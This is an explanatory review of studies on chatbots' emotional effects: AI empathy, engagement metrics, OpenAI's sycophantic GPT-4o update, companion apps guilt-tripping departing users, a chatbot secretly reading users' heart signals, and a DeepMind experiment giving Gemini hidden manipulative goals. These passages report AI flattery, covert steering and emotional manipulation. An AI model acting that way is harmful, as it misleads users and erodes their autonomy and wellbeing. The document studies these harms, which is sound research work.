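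On this evidence, GPT-4o could replace people in some preparatory work. A researcher who needs 50 mildly sad photographs could have the model choose them, and a developer could use it to flag replies that might upset people, for human reviewers to check. But correlation doesn't detect constant errors. A model that rated every photograph exactly one point sadder than people did would still correlate perfectly with their ratings, so GPT-4o's ratings would need calibrating against human ones before anyone used them as absolute levels.

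The models are a worse substitute for participants in an experiment, because in every comparison their 20 runs agreed with one another more than people do. If a chatbot's reply comforts most readers but makes a few panic, those few may matter most to a developer, and near-identical simulated readers will probably miss them. The human ratings were also public, some since 1999, so the models may have been trained on them. The items rated were single words and stock photographs, which are far simpler than a reply to someone's account of their divorce.

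### The author and the label

People might respond differently to sympathy from an AI model than from a person because of how it is worded or because they know a machine wrote it. Researchers can separate these effects by randomly assigning both the true author and the stated one. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, did this with Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot. About 455 participants described a complex situation in their own lives. They later read a reply written by Bing Chat or another person and labeled, correctly or not, as coming from one or the other. They rated from 1 to 7 how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for feeling heard.

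A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalysed the public data. Averaged across labels, Bing Chat's replies scored 5.74 and the human ones 5.17. Averaged across actual authorship, replies labelled as human scored 5.81 and those labelled as AI 5.13. The two effects were additive, so with accurate labels Bing Chat's replies would gain 0.57 points for their wording and lose 0.68 for the AI label, leaving them nearly equal to the human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also summarises the result as equal when the labels were accurate.

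Feeling heard is partly a judgement of the reply. Participants also reported simpler emotions, which changed less. USC, the researchers' university, reported that AI replies were associated with more hope and less distress. In the rerun data, each of these differences is only about 0.2 SD, compared with roughly 0.4 SD for feeling heard, and the label had no clear effect on hope or distress. Both differences could be due to chance, because the course page tests 11 emotions against both the true author and the label. Four of those 22 comparisons fall below the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one.

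*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reports a larger experiment that used medical questions from a Reddit forum. The researchers asked 1,454 people to imagine they were the patient and to rate one answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

| True author | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
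| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Here the wording mattered much more than the label, with an average difference of about 1.0 points for wording and 0.3 for the label. The physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and coders who did not know who wrote each answer found the physicians' answers far more hurried, so a doctor writing to her own patient might do better. The label effect is less certain than the wording effect because the researchers dropped anyone who misremembered the stated author, which left 978 people who believed a physician wrote what they read but only 476 who believed a chatbot did. If the groups started out equal, the people who remained in each may have differed.

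Other experiments have also found the label effect. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI model wrote every reply and only the stated author varied. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings or care, and it weakened when participants suspected the human had used AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers likewise found advice labeled "human + AI" no more empathetic than advice labeled as coming from AI alone.

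Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the nine studies as a course project with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 272 people. Participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited a minute for a reply they thought would come from either a person or an AI model. The human label raised perceived empathy by 0.47 SD, compared with 0.34 in the original. The sample was too small to show that the effect has grown.

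### Judging a reply and feeling better

In most of these measures, people judge the reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants separately whether a reply was empathetic, compassionate and caring, and whether reading it made them feel comforted, cared for and validated. Participants first chose between a human and ChatGPT, then received a reply from the one they chose. In the first three of four studies, where they imagined themselves in situations such as a father's death, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time.

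They nevertheless rated the AI replies higher. In the second study, the gap was 0.83 points on questions about the reply and 0.84 on questions about their own feelings. When the researchers used human replies selected for quality, the gaps shrank to 0.18 and 0.21. The two kinds of question may give such similar gaps because people are comforted by whatever they recognise as caring, or because they form one overall impression and answer every question from it. In the second case, adding questions about feelings to a survey of reply quality would provide little new information.

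People may sometimes feel better because they think support comes from a machine. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 people in total, on support after rude remarks and social slights. In the first two, which used simulated encounters, people who believed the support came from AI were less afraid of being judged and reported better well-being than people who believed it came from a coworker or a stranger. A third study found the same pattern in real interactions.

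This appears to conflict with Rubin's result, since both teams asked about feelings and got opposite answers. One possible explanation is that labeling a response as human helps when people want someone to share their feelings and hurts when they are embarrassed, but neither set of studies establishes this. In both, people reported how they felt soon after a brief exchange. Finding out whether months of such support relieve loneliness or create dependence would require a different kind of study.

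### A chatbot that receives bodily signals

Researchers have also given chatbots data on people's bodily signals. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a virtual-reality headset with built-in heart-rate and pupil sensors. Each person held four spoken conversations, of six to eight minutes, with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against opinions they had stated. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their last turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it and never mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

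In the first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't (95% interval for the difference 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

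Once participants knew about the sensing, the gap in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Disclosure always came halfway through, so the drop might equally be due to the disclosure, tiredness or practice. Opinions showed no corresponding drop.

Even if these effects are real, they don't show that reading a user's body signals makes a chatbot more persuasive. The model received the signals together with instructions about tone, and the instructions alone might have been enough. In an earlier test of the chatbot's replies, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both, but in only 38 of 252 when it had just the instructions. So the signals changed what the chatbot wrote, but nobody tested whether they had to be the user's own. A stricter control would keep the instructions and give the model another person's heartbeat.

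The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the signals. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't have them. A chatbot that makes more assertions and asks fewer questions might seem more persuasive whether or not it has understood anyone's feelings.

### Whether feeling explains persuasion

Wei and colleagues measured both feelings and opinions, so their experiment can address whether the chatbot persuaded people by changing their mood. They found no significant differences in positive mood, valence or arousal between conversations with and without the signals. Negative mood was slightly higher with the signals, but the difference was only borderline significant, without correction for the number of tests. These results don't support the idea that the chatbot persuaded people by making them feel good, but they are only weak evidence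 against it, because an experiment with 24 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 SD or more.

A larger sample would still leave a problem of interpretation. Researchers often estimate how much of an effect runs through a feeling by multiplying two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

The indirect effect of a conversation through a feeling is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the conversation's effect on the feeling and *b* is how much more people's opinions change for each extra point of that feeling. Suppose a chatbot raises hope by half a point, and each point of hope goes with four more points of agreement. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, or a quarter of an 8-point persuasive effect. Random assignment makes the estimate of *a* trustworthy, but not the estimate of *b*, because people who have just been convinced that a policy will work may feel hopeful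 as a result.

If a is close to zero, however, the feeling can't explain much, whatever b is. For example, anger can't explain much of the drop in persuasion when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, because average anger was nearly the same in every group.

In charity appeals, too, feelings and decisions don't always change together. Wei and colleagues describe earlier experiments, including *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), in which a charity chatbot's emotional language or written personality changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

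The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that information matters more than emotion for opinions. In the first experiment, the conditions in which people said they had learned more, on average, also tended to increase support for the petition more (a correlation of 0.87). In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.85 for support but −0.16 for signing, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight conditions. This is indirect evidence about emotion, because a conversation can teach people something and alarm them at the same time. Feelings could also have contributed to signing, which learning did not predict.

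Few large trials measure both felt emotion and belief change. The biggest persuasion experiments have tens of thousands of participants but focus on opinions, and the biggest empathy studies focus on comfort. Most of the evidence that emotion doesn't play a large role in changing beliefs comes from chatbots arguing about policy, often with instructions to use facts. A chatbot designed to frighten people might work quite differently. To find out, researchers would have to vary its emotional wording while keeping its information the same.

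## Engagement, approval and attachment

Companies that run chatbots rarely give users a mood questionnaire, but they record what millions of people do every day. These records, called engagement metrics, cover use, such as minutes and messages, and approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. They are far larger than the data from any experiment. It is less clear that they measure emotional attachment to a chatbot, since people also return to things they simply find useful, such as a good dictionary.

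### What the metrics record

Time spent is hard to measure. A company knows when each message arrived, but not whether the user spent the next ten minutes reading the reply or doing something else, so it has to decide how long a gap between messages ends a session. Message counts avoid that problem but depend on the format, since a person typing may put several questions into one message while a person speaking may ask them one at a time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted minutes instead for this reason.

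The return rate is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a week. It doesn't record why they came back or whether they had a choice, and some people use whichever assistant their employer pays for.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record approval directly, but only from people who choose to rate. They can rate a reply as soon as they read it, before they know whether the advice was good.

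In a pairwise vote, a person sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Ranking sites convert many such votes into ratings, often with a formula borrowed from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. A vote records which reply a person preferred, but not how strongly or why. They may have chosen it because it was correct, friendly or long. Statisticians can partly correct for the effects of length and formatting.

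Companies also use these metrics to compare versions of a chatbot. In an A/B test, they randomly give some users a new version and leave the rest with the old one. Because users are assigned at random, as in a persuasion trial, the company can attribute an increase in thumbs-ups to the new version, but it can't tell from the increase what users were approving of.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a bookkeeper uses a chatbot at the end of every month because it once caught an expensive error, but would switch to a better one without regret. A widower talks to the same chatbot every evening because the house is quiet. Both return reliably and give it a thumbs-up. A third person asks how long to boil an egg, reads the answer and closes the window.

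The return rate and the ratings can't distinguish the bookkeeper from the widower. Long sessions are also a poor clue for an individual, because a novelist revising a manuscript may spend more time with a chatbot than the widower does. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots, which are built for friendship or romance, as with professional ones such as ChatGPT, but that is a difference between products.

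The person with the egg got exactly what he wanted, but engagement metrics record only one message and a few seconds of use. He would have looked more engaged if the chatbot had rambled and made him ask again.

The widower's case is the most worrying because his use could rise as his life gets worse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. According to Hedrih's summary of the results, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. If so, a company would record a user's growing isolation as growing engagement. But the researchers did not randomly assign chatbot use, so something else, such as an illness that keeps a person at home, could increase both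 loneliness and chatbot use.

OpenAI analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Averages can hide changes in such a small group. If 1% of users, starting from average use, doubled their time with a chatbot, the overall average would rise by only 1%.

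### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned from an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that approval doesn't capture all of a model's effects on users. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

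The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

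A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If *w* is the weight on approval, then

total reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The flattering reply outscores the frank one only when w is above 0.4. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.45 would therefore teach the model to give the flattering reply instead of the frank one, even though users' tastes and the quality of the two replies stayed the same.

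Before its launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked the model. Such tests record thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not asked its testers to look for it. The company gave more weight to the users' ratings and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

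The A/B test was also a weak check because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to win approval will do well on such a test, whether it wins approval by being useful or by flattering people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

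After two days of watching how people used the update, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to block launches over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. The most important change is probably the willingness to block a launch despite good A/B results. In April, people who had talked to the model at length had already warned the company, but it had no rule for putting their warning ahead of the ratings.

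### Experiments with flattering chatbots

The update was an extreme case of a common behavior. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

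Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. The version of their paper published in *Science* in March 2026 includes three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI model. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

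| Effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one (points on a 1–7 scale) | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

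In each experiment, people preferred the replies that left them less willing to attempt repair, which here means apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. So a company that chose between these two chatbots by users' ratings or intention to return would pick the one that made reconciliation less likely.

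However, the live chat compared two extremes. One version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The gap of 0.49 points could mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. The ratings have the same problem, because people may have disliked the criticism rather than liked the flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval.

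It is also unclear whether less repair was a bad result in the live chat. In the imagined disputes, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. But the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers heard only one side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. "Likelihood of asking again" is also only what people said they would do, and nobody tracked whether they came back.

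The second experiment separates approval from influence more clearly. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and were 0.67 points more likely to say they would return. But the stated author made no detectable difference to the reply's influence, measured by how right participants felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict. Ratings would therefore have misled a developer who used them as a stand-in for influence.

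Longer conversations can also accompany more serious harm. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is a correlation, and people with stronger delusions may both talk longer and receive more endorsement.

### Flattery without persuasion

In Frantzi and colleagues' voice experiment on feminism, flattery was associated with good feelings but not with changed opinions. The estimated association with opinion change was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.4, so an effect as large as the shift the model caused when not instructed to take a side could have gone undetected. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show that flattery has no influence, and the apparent conflict with Cheng's results may not be real.

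The two teams also meant different things by sycophancy. In Cheng's experiments, the message itself was flattering. The chatbot told people they had behaved well, and they then felt surer that they had. In the voice experiment, sycophancy referred to the model's manner, so the model could praise a user's insight while arguing against the user's view. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the stated reasons of 92% of users who agreed with it but only 25% of those who didn't. It mostly reassured the others and changed the subject.

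These results are compatible if people are easily persuaded of flattering conclusions about themselves, but a flattering manner does little to persuade them of political conclusions. To test that, researchers would have to assign the manner and the conclusion separately.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Attachment takes longer to develop than the one conversation Cheng's participants had. Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life) and emotional dependence (which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it).

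The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a subject of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked). This produced nine groups, and differences between them at the end are evidence of the effects of form and subject.

People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Because they were randomly assigned, the difference supports the conclusion that voice made people talk for longer, though the same conversation may simply take longer by voice than by text.

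Participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, and their daily averages ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who talked more finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot than others with the same starting scores. This result best fits public fears about chatbots, but it is a correlation. Adjusting for starting scores rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that heavy users were lonelier to begin with, but an event during the month could still have caused both the loneliness and the heavier use. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result.

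The March 2025 version of the paper also reports that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment undermines the random assignment, because the chatbot's form affected how long people used it. If voice leads even casual users to talk for six minutes, for example, then a voice user who averages six minutes is an ordinary participant, while a text user with the same average is unusually keen. The adjustment therefore compares different kinds of people. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues report no main effects of the assigned conditions, while heavier voluntary use still predicted worse outcomes.

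The groups that talked for longer because of voice did not end up detectably lonelier. This is only weak evidence that extra time itself does no harm, because the difference was under two minutes a day and voice could have had benefits that cancelled out a small harm.

Across all nine groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Most participants also had little attachment to measure, with dependence averaging 1.45 after the first week on a scale that starts at 1, so the trial may reveal little about people who already depend on a companion.

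### Five days of personal advice

Many companies now let chatbots remember past conversations, which raises the worry that being remembered makes people feel attached. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their lives and personalities, or one that received neither.

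People felt about 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each daily session, and also came to find it more useful and competent. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness, which averaged 4.22 when the chatbot was personalised with the questionnaire, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without personalisation. Participants noticed the personalisation, so subtlety doesn't explain the lack of a detectable effect.

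Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise in closeness to repeated exposure. That is the most likely explanation, but they did not randomly assign the number of sessions. The topic changed every day, and the analysis excluded the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out, some of whom may have disliked the chatbot. Adding a comparison group that had its first conversation on the fifth day would have separated the effect of familiarity from that of the day's topic.

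The rise in closeness doesn't need an emotional explanation. All the measures rose together, so people could have felt closer to the chatbot because they found it more useful, as a bookkeeper might grow fond of her software. They could also have found it more useful because they felt closer to it.

The number of personal details participants disclosed rose faster from day to day when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but these participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate. This analysis was exploratory, and the overall difference was small (3.34 disclosures against 3.04 without personalisation) and narrowly missed statistical significance. If the result holds up, companies could use conversations to measure growing trust that questionnaires would miss.

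People were also less willing to agree to follow either personalised chatbot's advice on the first day. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise must have caused the difference in that group, perhaps by making it sound presumptuous. Differences between chatbots with and without memory can therefore come from their instructions as well as from memory itself.

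After five days, people whose chatbot was not personalised and people with the memory chatbot were less comfortable asking other humans for advice than at the start. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no such drop for friends and experts. Again there was no group without a chatbot, but the difference between the randomly assigned groups is harder to dismiss, at least for experts, where it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Counting people's messages to a chatbot would not reveal its effect on their other relationships.

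How a chatbot behaves towards users may affect them more than whether it remembers past conversations. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. This had some effect on attachment. Access to past conversations made users more likely to see the chatbot as a friend, but did not affect their social and emotional health or how appealing they found the chatbot.

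### When use is evidence of a hold

A chatbot has an emotional hold on someone if their feelings about it, or how bad it feels to stop, keep them using it more than its usefulness would explain. Use alone can't establish this, but it is better evidence when it changes while usefulness stays the same, or when people continue after deciding to stop.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the app answered the goodbye with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or describing the character as physically holding them back. When the researchers tested these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, the most effective raised engagement after the goodbye as much as fourteenfold. People normally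 write very little after saying goodbye, so a fourteenfold increase may still be only a few messages.

These extra messages are stronger evidence that the app has a hold on the user than an hour of ordinary chat would be, because the user had already said they were leaving and the app's reply offered no new help. They are still weak evidence of attachment, because the researchers' analysis suggests that people stayed out of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. Someone who writes back to complain about being guilt-tripped, for example, is not showing attachment to the app.

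To measure lasting attachment, a company would need to know what happens when people can't use the chatbot. It could compare heavy users' mood, sleep and contact with friends during an outage with those in an ordinary week. It could also ask them whether they would like to use the chatbot less, then check whether they manage to. The bookkeeper would be annoyed by an outage and switch to a spreadsheet. The widower might be distressed, or he might ring his sister, and the company couldn't tell which from his message count.

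A company that measures only how long people keep chatting after they say goodbye could misjudge its own interests. In De Freitas and colleagues' final experiment, the tactics that kept people talking also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

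## How manipulation is measured

Researchers can't measure manipulation just by asking people whether it happened to them, because people can feel manipulated by an honest argument or well advised after a successful trick. Researchers therefore need a definition they can apply to the conversation itself.

### A definition based on process

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by how it works. An AI model's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

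- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
- It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade people's ability to make their own decisions.

Rational persuasion also changes minds, but through relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot is trying to sell sleep tablets to a mother. If it accurately reports how many people slept better in a trial, that is rational persuasion. If it suggests that only a careless mother would risk another bad night, it is manipulating her through guilt. If it invents the trial, it is deceiving her, which El-Sayed and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation because it plants a false belief. If it refuses to release her prescription until she buys the tablets, that is coercion, which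 works openly by leaving her no acceptable alternative. If it adds the tablets to her basket with a box she can untick, it is nudging her by arranging the choice so that one option is easier.

The border between nudging and manipulation is the least clear of these borders. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as separate, but El-Sayed and colleagues include default options among the ways an AI model can influence people. They also consider some ways of presenting a choice manipulative, such as those that hide the most relevant information. With the ticked box, a customer may pay for tablets she never chose if she is in too much of a hurry to check her basket. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that real conversations often mix honest and manipulative influence, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise but also shames clients about their bodies.

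### A frightening truth and a flood of facts

A warning that a boiler is leaking carbon monoxide should frighten people, because the fear helps them act in time. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that emotion can be part of good reasoning, and they define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers. By their definition, the boiler warning is rational persuasion.

A true warning can cause more fear than the danger justifies. A chatbot might correctly report that a medicine kills one patient in a million and then describe one patient's last hour in detail. Every sentence is accurate, but the reader may end up as frightened as if the risk were one in ten. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists creating an emotion that makes an action seem more appropriate than it is as a manipulative tactic. By that standard, the chatbot's account is manipulative even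 though it is true. But a judge needs to know how large the danger is to apply the standard, and the transcript may not include that information.

Presenting many accurate but one-sided facts is harder to classify. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, but El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking as a way to steer people, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. A chatbot could describe a fund's ten best years accurately and leave out the two in which it lost half its value. Lawyers also select facts that help their case, but the jury knows this and hears the other side too. Someone who takes a chatbot for a neutral assistant doesn't know that it is arguing for one side and doesn't hear the other.

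The number of factual claims can also matter. El-Sayed and colleagues count an argument as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion if the audience can't understand its language, and a listener who receives 30 claims in ten minutes may be just as unable to evaluate them. The most persuasive chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments made many factual claims and had instructions to hide their purpose. Under this definition, those conversations are at best on the border between rational persuasion and manipulation, even when the claims were true.

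### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, whatever happens next. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, for example when good nutritional advice leads someone to cook a meal that harms a child with an unknown allergy. Manipulation can also have a good outcome, for example when invented statistics frighten a smoker into quitting. El-Sayed and colleagues would still count the lie as a wrong, though other considerations could outweigh it.

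According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A developer can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment to test whether its model could, but it can count manipulative tactics in transcripts before releasing the model.

Researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative means (propensity) and how far it succeeds in changing beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm.

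### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, measured both in nine studies published in March 2026. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom (3,590 people in total), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). The model was Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions:

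- **Explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics to achieve it.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- **Control.** Participants turned over six information cards that favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.

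The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants gave their opinion before and after, then had two chances to act on it.

| Subject | Opinion | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate part of a $3 bonus |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to talk to a financial adviser | Invest an extra $1 bonus |
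| Health | Which of two food supplements is preferable | Ask to talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end. For example, one of the two invented sleep tablets worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other worked more slowly and had few side effects.

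The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person who began neutral or on the persuader's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that side's end of the scale. For example, someone who began at 60 out of 100 had to reach 80. Among people who began on the other side, the researchers counted those who crossed the midpoint.

### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues compare the conditions using odds ratios. In the finance studies, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly steered model and 328 did not, so the odds were 316 ÷ 328, or 0.96. Among people who read the cards, 99 strengthened their belief and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio, calculated from unrounded figures, is 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that people were equally likely to strengthen their belief in both conditions.

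With the model, 49% of people strengthened their belief, compared with 17% with the cards, so the model's share was about 2.9 times as large. The odds ratio, 4.76, is higher because odds ratios exaggerate such comparisons when the outcome is common.

To find the uncertainty, researchers work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/316 + 1/328 + 1/99 + 1/489) ≈ 0.136

The logarithm of 4.76 is 1.56. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95% interval from 3.65 to 6.21.

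Each cell below gives two odds ratios relative to the cards, first for explicit steering and then for non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Changed sides | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
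| Action without money | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Action with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

### Why health looked safer than finance

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary for Google DeepMind, says the model was least effective on health. The odds ratios fit that description, but they depend on the cards as much as on the model. The explicitly steered model strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible people in the health studies, compared with 49% in finance. Its odds ratio in health was only 1.04 because the cards did almost as well, at 58%.

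Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that people may have found the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, more convincing than the finance cards, which looked like analysts' opinions. The chatbot also seems to have been worse in the health studies. Participants there rated its helpfulness at about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other subjects, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suggest that safety training on medical topics made the chatbot stick closely to its instructions. The low odds ratios therefore don't show that people are hard to influence about their health.

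The finance result for money may not reflect manipulation alone. Participants could invest their extra bonus only in the plan they had just chosen, even if they had rejected the model's advice. Some may have invested because discussing the plan made them more confident in it, which regulators would not consider manipulation.

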